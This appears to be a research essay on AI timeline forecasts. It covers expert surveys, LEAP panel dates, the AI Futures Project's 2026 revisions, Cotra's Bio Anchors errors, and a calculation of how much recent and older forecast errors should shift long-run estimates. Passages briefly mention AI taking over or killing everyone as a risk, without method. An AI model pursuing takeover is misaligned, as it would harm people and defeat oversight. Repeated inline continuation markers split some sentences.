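Revisions offer a partial way to judge forecasts that nobody can score yet. Unbiased forecasters can't tell in advance whether new information will make their dates earlier or later, so over time their revisions should go both ways. The HLMI median has apparently moved earlier in each new round. This is some evidence that the 2016 date was too late, but it is weak because there have been only three moves and the first was by a single year.

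The survey of 2012 and 2013 makes the trend less clear. Its median date for HLMI was 2040, 21 years earlier than the 2016 panel's. Its definition of HLMI was less demanding, requiring machines that could do most human jobs as well as a typical person. Its respondents were also different people, so the later date in 2016 is not a revision by the same group. Attendees at conferences on AGI gave a median of 2040, and attendees at a conference on the philosophy of AI gave 2048. These differences show that the choice of question and respondents can matter more than several years of AI progress. In the 2023 survey, too, people who had taken their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others did.

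### All tasks and all jobs

The date for full automation was 75 years after the date for HLMI in the 2016 survey, 104 years after it in 2022 and 69 years after it in 2023. This is strange because jobs consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every job, or be very close to it.

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Some respondents may have thought of physical work only when asked about jobs. Others may have predicted when employers would replace their staff, although the question was about when machines could do the work.

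The order of the questions is another possible cause. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job that would be among the last to be automated, so they had just been thinking about the work that would take longest. People who answered the HLMI question had no such prompt, and their answers don't fit the forecasts for single tasks. The combined forecast was 2047 for every task, but 2050 for solving a famous mathematical problem, which is one of those tasks. Different people answered the two questions, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves, but those who forecast HLMI seem to have allowed too little time for the hardest tasks on the survey's list.

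Another part of the survey supports this explanation. Researchers estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it. Assuming a steady pace, the median answer implied that the area would reach human-level performance in 19 years, which is much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 years for full automation. Researchers answering the HLMI question may have pictured a typical area of AI instead of the slowest one.

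Adamczewski combined the two sets of answers and used medians instead of averages. On his analysis, the median expert gives the automation of all tasks or occupations a 20% chance by 2048, a 50% chance by 2073 and an 80% chance by 2103. Experts disagreed sharply, and the middle half of their probabilities for 2048 ran from 1% to 60%. For full automation by 2080 or 2100, most gave a probability near zero or near 100%. Adamczewski also found that other writers had reported the HLMI date far more widely than the later full-automation date.

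These figures limit how much we can infer from task errors about the surveys' long-run dates. Forecasting a task three or five years too late is a small error compared with the 69-year gap between a panel's answers to two nearly identical questions. AI Impacts itself advises readers to treat the forecasts as rough estimates.

### The LEAP panel's date for AGI

The LEAP panel's definition of AGI is more precise and leaves out physical work. It requires a commercially available AI system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of each job's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

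The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. The experts' date of 2050 is the median year if that happens. It is easy to misread as an even chance of AGI by 2050, but the overall chance by then is lower:

0.8 × 0.5 = 40%

The experts gave an 80% chance that AGI comes before 2100, so their overall chance reaches 50% when the chance conditional on AGI coming before 2100 reaches 62.5%. They put that conditional chance at 75% by 2065. If it rises evenly from 2050, it reaches 62.5% in about 2057. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, with a median year of 2047.

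LEAP's date of 2057 for AGI is ten years later than the 2023 survey's date for HLMI, although AGI as LEAP defines it should be easier to reach. The panels have different members, and some LEAP members may expect their colleagues to take years to agree. The comparison is another reason not to read much into a ten-year difference between surveys.

The panel's long-run views changed only a little while AI was beating several of the panel's short-run forecasts. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, members predicted AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The average rose more, from 7.50 to 7.89, among the superforecasters, who had generally expected slower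 progress.

### The AI Futures Project's revisions

The AI Futures Project, unlike a survey panel, calculates its dates with a model that depends directly on the current pace of AI progress. Its dates have moved in both directions. In *AI 2027*, AI takes over AI research in 2027. In November 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that the group's own dates were already somewhat later than the scenario's when it was published, and that he now usually gave a date of around 2030. By August 2026 he gave a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only automated researchers than the world's best human team without AI.

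In November 2026 the group moved its dates earlier again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that the superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

The main reason was METR's estimate that the pace of progress at Anthropic had doubled, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI itself. The group concluded that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which is 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). Less than three months earlier, a speed-up that large by November had a less than 4% chance in even the fastest version of the group's model.

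Here a short-run underestimate directly affects the long-run date, because the speed of AI research helps determine when AI can take over that research. Lifland and colleagues extended several recent trends without assuming further acceleration, and mostly got dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. When they kept only the model runs that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, the median was February 2027. The date was later when they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, because growth from 1.2-fold to 1.7-fold was less steep than the growth in most of those runs.

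The new dates are less certain than this agreement suggests. The group had just discovered a large error in its model and wasn't sure what had caused it. METR's estimate has a wide range, and outsiders can't check it properly. Several of the extrapolations also rely on Anthropic's own data or on what its staff said about their productivity.

Other people changed their forecasts at the same time. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030 and that Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within six to 12 months, though many people remain sceptical. Many of these changes followed the same METR report, so they shouldn't count as independent evidence.

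A superhuman AI researcher would need far fewer skills than HLMI. A laboratory could replace its researchers with AI years before any robot can wire a house, so the last skills AI learns may not matter much to someone worried about its dangers. A reader of AI Impacts' summary of the 2023 survey objected that HLMI and full automation are the wrong milestones to watch, because AI could kill everyone before either arrives.

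### Short-run accuracy and long-run views

If the people who forecast best over a few years agreed about the distant future, their agreement would be a useful guide. The 2022 persuasion tournament is the most direct test of this. The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with known answers correlated with their estimates of various risks to humanity by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

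This result concerns the risk from AGI rather than when it will arrive. Someone who expects AGI in 2035 can think it less dangerous than someone who expects it in 2080. Accuracy was also measured mostly on questions about subjects other than AI.

The tournament might also have missed a real connection. Accuracy differed little between the groups of participants, with only 0.18 standard deviations between the best and the worst, and a score based on 38 questions contains a lot of luck. Suppose that only a quarter of the variation in individual scores reflected lasting skill. A true correlation of 0.4 between skill and beliefs about risk would then show up as

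0.4 × √0.25 = 0.2

so a weak connection could easily disappear in the noise.

Respondents to the AI Digest survey forecast both benchmark scores for 2025 and the date of HLMI. They were about right on the scores, but those who expected HLMI after 2030 forecast them at least as well as those who expected it sooner. The results for 2025 therefore give no reason to prefer one group's dates to the other's. They also do not establish that the respondents' HLMI date of 2030 is about right, though the AI Futures Project mentions that they would "naively indicate" this.

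One explanation, from Epoch AI, is that people can agree about future benchmark scores but disagree about what they mean. At the time of an exchange that Epoch AI cites, Lifland's median date for AGI was about 2031. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, has argued that AGI is decades away. A crucial difference between them is how far they trust benchmarks as a measure of progress towards AGI. Someone with Erdil's view could predict every score correctly and still expect AGI decades later than Lifland. Underestimates of scores are therefore evidence against late AGI forecasts that were based on slow benchmark progress, but not against Erdil's argument.

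One question from the 2022 tournament will test a date directly. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and experts gave 9%. The experts had also been closer on AI's test scores, so in this case the more accurate group expected AGI sooner, although two groups are far too few to establish a pattern. If Bostrom does affirm it, the result will favour the experts by nine to one. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only

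0.99 / 0.91 ≈ 1.09

which would hardly change how much anyone should trust either group.

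## Whether the recent errors offset the older ones

Past errors suggest opposite corrections to forecasts of human-level AI. Forecasts from the 1950s and 1960s greatly overestimated the pace of AI progress, while most forecasts of test scores since 2021 have underestimated it. A forecaster could rely only on the newer record, rely only on the older one, treat the two as cancelling out, or set both aside and look at the evidence about AI itself. Few writers argue for exactly one of these approaches, but several come close.

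### Letting the newer record replace the older

In 2015, the journalist Dylan Matthews argued that worry about AI might be a wrong turn for the effective altruism movement. In *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026), he says this was a bad mistake and that he now trusts the people who were predicting transformative AI back then "much, much more". Part of his evidence is their short-run accuracy. In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026, and Matthews puts the likely figure at $650 billion to $700 billion.

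Matthews works for the organisation formerly called Open Philanthropy, so he isn't a neutral judge of this community, and he picked the group after it had succeeded. He also mentions the Extropians, futurists whose predictions went badly wrong. The two groups overlap. According to Muehlhauser, Eliezer Yudkowsky participated heavily in the Extropians' mailing list.

A better argument for discarding the old record is that the old methods were different. Muehlhauser judged the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's 1965 attack on AI largely correct about the hand-written programs of the time, and for roughly the right reasons. In 1961 Claude Shannon suggested that recognising patterns might require a new type of computer, in which groups of components performed a function together and no single one had an easily described job, which is a fair description of a neural network. If the early forecasts failed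 because rule-based programs could never have done what they predicted, their failure is weak evidence about deep learning.

However, Muehlhauser was unsure whether Dreyfus would have persuaded him in 1965. Today's forecasters are in the same position, since critics of deep learning may already have found a flaw as serious as the one Dreyfus saw, but nobody can be sure yet.

A reader of Eli Lifland's *Personal forecasting retrospective* (2022) argued that the forecasts all seemed to have underestimated progress, so human-level AI would probably come sooner than expected too. Lifland answered that a few data points didn't justify a large change, and that an earlier review of Metaculus forecasts had found weak evidence of the opposite error.

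### Letting the two records cancel

No one seems to argue that the two sets of errors cancel and leave only wider uncertainty. The philosopher Toby Ord also favors wide uncertainty in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), but for a different reason. He argues that well-informed people disagree so much about when AI will transform the world that giving a narrow range would mean treating others as very unlikely to have the better view. His own median is 2038, with an 80% range from three to 100 years away.

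Ord adds that many of the experts are less certain than their reputations suggest. Daniel Kokotajlo, whom people associate with very early dates, considered 2028 the most likely year when Ord wrote, but gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His 80% range ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord worries that people who hear only one year from such a forecast will treat the whole view as discredited once that year passes. Some of the older forecasts' bad reputation may have arisen this way, since Good gave error ranges that people seldom repeat.

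Ord's argument for a wide range depends on experts continuing to disagree. If they came to agree, his argument would be weaker, but someone who relied on the two conflicting records would still have reason to keep the range wide.

### Trusting only the older record

The argument for giving the older record more weight is that Simon, Good and Minsky were forecasting something close to human-level AI, while most recent forecasts concern single tasks. Progress on single tasks has misled people before. Some researchers in the 1950s and 1960s believed that anyone who understood great chess playing would understand the core of human thought, according to a history of the field that Muehlhauser quotes. Computers mastered chess in 1997, but they still lacked many other human mental abilities.

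Ord makes a related point in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026). AI keeps going from poor to near-perfect scores on one benchmark after another, but this doesn't show how many benchmarks remain. There may be one more layer of ability to master, or ten. AI can't reach human level until it has mastered the slowest skill, so early success on the others may not make it get there sooner.

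No recent author seems to conclude that the older record of optimism should outweigh the recent underestimates. Armstrong and Sotala came close in 2012, when they warned that new predictions might share the biases of the failed ones. In *The Rage of the AI Guy*, the essayist Freddie deBoer relies on a much broader pattern than AI forecasting, suggesting that people should distrust the impulse to believe they live in the most important time in human history.

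The older record is weak evidence. Because of censoring, forecasts of human-level AI would show a run of failures even if those that gave later dates were sound. Long-range forecasts in general are also hard to learn from. Open Philanthropy examined past exercises that looked at least ten years ahead and found that forecasters often stated their predictions too vaguely to score and rarely said how confident they were.

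The third reason is that AI researchers have already reacted to the early failures. The phrase "AI winter" comes from a 1984 panel where senior researchers warned colleagues not to raise expectations too high. If today's forecasters have learned to be cautious, a reader who pushes their dates later because of the overoptimistic forecasts of the 1960s is correcting for the same error twice.

### Setting both records aside

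In the discussion of *The case for AGI by 2030*, a defender of the article told a critic that its argument didn't rest on company leaders' forecasts. No author seems to make the broader claim that track records don't matter at all. But a forecaster with good evidence about what drives AI progress could reasonably say that other people's past errors are irrelevant.

The best test of this approach is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report. She estimated how much computing it would take to train a human-level system, partly by comparison with the human brain, and how fast the available computing would grow. Her central date was in the 2050s. Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) finds that most of her assumptions held up but one ruined the result. She expected improved algorithms to make computing about 30% more effective each year, but the real figure was about 200%. Cotra had relied mainly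 on one paper about image recognition and had said that she spent the least time on this part.

With smaller errors added, the forecast implied that effective computing would grow 3.6 times a year, when it actually grew 10.7 times. A gap that would take 20 years to close at the slower rate takes, at the faster one,

20 × ln(3.6) / ln(10.7) ≈ 11 years

Putting the real growth rates into a 2023 version of the model, by Tom Davidson, moved its date for AGI from 2043 to 2030.

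Better evidence about one input therefore changed the forecast date by more than any reasonable correction for past forecasting errors would have, which supports the case for direct evidence. But in 2020 nobody knew which input was wrong, and Cotra's report gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical median. A forecaster with a detailed model still has to estimate how wrong it might be, and the errors of earlier forecasts are some of the best evidence about that.

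Lifland and Kokotajlo used past errors more directly. They found that the world had moved at 65% of the pace in *AI 2027* and slowed the rest of the scenario to that pace. This moved its main event, a rapid takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence, from 2027 to between late 2027 and mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing and staff moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. A full correction made sense because they were adjusting a scenario for errors in its own early stages. A forecast for 20 years ahead is much less closely tied to the milestones of the past few years.

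### Twenty milestones that count as two

An illustrative calculation shows how much of a short-run error should carry over to a long-run forecast. It measures each error as

error = ln(actual waiting time / predicted waiting time)

The error is 0 for an event that arrives on time, −0.69 for one that takes half as long as predicted, and +0.69 for one that takes twice as long.

Errors in AI forecasts are not independent, because the same language models often achieve several milestones and the same habits of thought affect several forecasts. If 20 milestones took half the predicted time on average, this would therefore be weaker evidence that forecasters underestimate AI progress than 20 independent errors would be. Todd, for example, traces his low forecasts largely to two mistakes. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded *AI 2027* by category for a similar reason, since seven of its 15 numerical predictions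 for 2025 concerned computing power.

A correlation of 0.5 means that half the variation in the errors comes from causes that all 20 milestones share. The number of independent cases that would carry the same weight is then

20 / (1 + 19 × 0.5) ≈ 1.9

Two more assumptions are necessary. The first is how much errors vary from task to task. A spread (standard deviation) of 0.8 means that the forecast for a typical task is off by a factor of about 2.2 in either direction. The second is how large a bias all AI forecasts might share, including forecasts of human-level AI. A spread of 0.3 means assuming, before looking at the milestones, about a two-thirds chance that AI events in general take between 0.74 and 1.35 times as long as predicted.

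The share of the observed error that should carry over is the variance of the common bias, divided by that variance plus the variance of the milestones' average:

0.3² / (0.3² + 0.8² / 1.9) ≈ 0.21

Only about a fifth of the error carries over, so a forecast of 20 years becomes

20 × e^(0.21 × −0.69) ≈ 17 years

The milestones arrived in half the predicted time, but the long-run forecast shortens by only about 14%.

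### Changing the assumptions

| Change to the assumptions | A 20-year forecast becomes |
| --- | --- |
| None | 17.3 years |
| Errors independent (correlation 0) | 12.0 years |
| Correlation 0.8 | 18.1 years |
| Spread of the common bias 0.1 | 19.6 years |
| Spread of the common bias 0.6 | 14.0 years |
| Spread between tasks 0.4 | 14.0 years |
| 100 milestones instead of 20 | 17.2 years |
| Milestones took 80% of the predicted time | 19.1 years |

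Adding 80 more milestones makes almost no difference. At a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number would count as only two independent cases. A long list of benchmarks that AI beat early therefore provides much less evidence than the same number of independent cases would.

The answer depends mostly on how much of the recent error came from a bias common to all AI forecasts and how much came from a surprise that affected only these milestones. The correlation and the spread of the common bias both describe this split, and nobody has measured either. The record suggests that the common bias is modest. If people routinely expected every kind of AI progress to take twice as long as it does, robots and driverless taxis would also have arrived earlier than forecast, but they mostly came late.

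The average error is also doubtful. Any list of early arrivals exaggerates it, because the list leaves out milestones that haven't arrived yet. In Levermore's full count, the 2016 survey was about right overall. If the average error were closer to zero, the 20-year forecast would barely change.

Lifland's 2022 revision is a rough comparison. AI had reached about 50% on MATH in less than a quarter of the time that Hypermind's forecasters expected, and Lifland had made a similar mistake. He moved his median for transformative AI from about 2060 to about 2050, which cut the remaining time from 38 years to 28. With MATH as its only case, the calculation would have cut it to about 32 years. His other reasons included Kokotajlo's work and some rethinking of his own doubts. He called his method "very brittle" because he had no clear model of which abilities AI still lacked.

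He should have revised his forecast more for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a task much closer to MATH. He moved his median for gold from 2047 to 2033, and AI reached that standard in 2025. A forecaster can apply most of the correction from one error to a similar task and still adjust too little, while the same error may only slightly change a forecast of human-level AI.

### Adding the older failures

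The same measure works for the early forecasts, although their errors are still growing because human-level AI hasn't arrived.

| Forecast | Predicted wait | Wait by 2026 | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good, 1959 | 20 years | 67 years | 3.4 |
| Simon, 1960 | 20 years | 66 years | 3.3 |
| Good, 1962 | 16 years | 64 years | 4.0 |
| Minsky, 1967 (taking a generation as 25 years) | 25 years | 59 years | 2.4 |
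| Good, 1970 | 24 years | 56 years | 2.3 |

On average these events have already taken three times as long as predicted, an error of about +1.1. With a correlation of 0.5, the five forecasts count as about 1.7 independent cases, almost as many as the 20 recent milestones. Treating the two groups as independent of each other gives these results:

| Evidence used | A 20-year forecast becomes |
| --- | --- |
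| Recent milestones only | 17 years |
| Older failures only | 25 years |
| Both | 21 years |
| Neither | 20 years |

The older overestimates of progress slightly more than offset the recent underestimates, because the two groups contain nearly the same number of effectively independent cases and the older errors were larger. If all the errors were independent, the 20 recent milestones would outweigh the five old forecasts, and the combined estimate would be about 15 years.

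The table probably makes the older record look stronger than it is. Good made three of the five forecasts, so their correlation may be well above 0.5, and Simon's essay wasn't clearly about human-level AI. Anyone who accepts that deep learning made the old failures less relevant should also give them less weight. Halving their weight brings the combined answer down to about 19 years. All of these results are within a few years of the original forecast, which is a small change compared with how much experts disagree.

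### Why wider uncertainty works in both directions

Combining the two records in this way shrinks the spread of the common bias from 0.3 to 0.24, because the calculation treats every extra case as information. But the strong disagreement between the records is a reason for wider uncertainty. Events took half as long as predicted in one group and at least three times as long in the other. Under the assumptions above, a gap that large would occur only about one time in 30, so the assumed spread of 0.8 is probably too small.

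A larger spread can leave the median at 20 years and still change the chance of extreme dates a great deal. If the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, the probabilities are as follows:

| Arrival | Spread 0.8 | Spread 1.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Within 5 years | 4% | 12% |
| Within 10 years | 19% | 28% |
| After more than 40 years | 19% | 28% |
| After more than 80 years | 4% | 12% |

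The wider spread triples both the chance of arrival within five years and the chance of a wait of more than 80 years. A spread of 1.2 is not extreme, since the range Ord gives for Forethought implies a spread of about 1.1 on the early side of his median and 1.7 on the late side.

People often remember only the times AI arrived later than forecast. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes critics who concluded that they had nothing to worry about because Cotra's model could be wrong, when its main error turned out to be predicting too late a date. In *On being wrong about AI*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls once saying that his uncertainty about superhuman AI was "in the exponent" and that it might take thousands of years. He now thinks he was wrong not to consider more seriously that AI might begin to transform civilisation within a decade.
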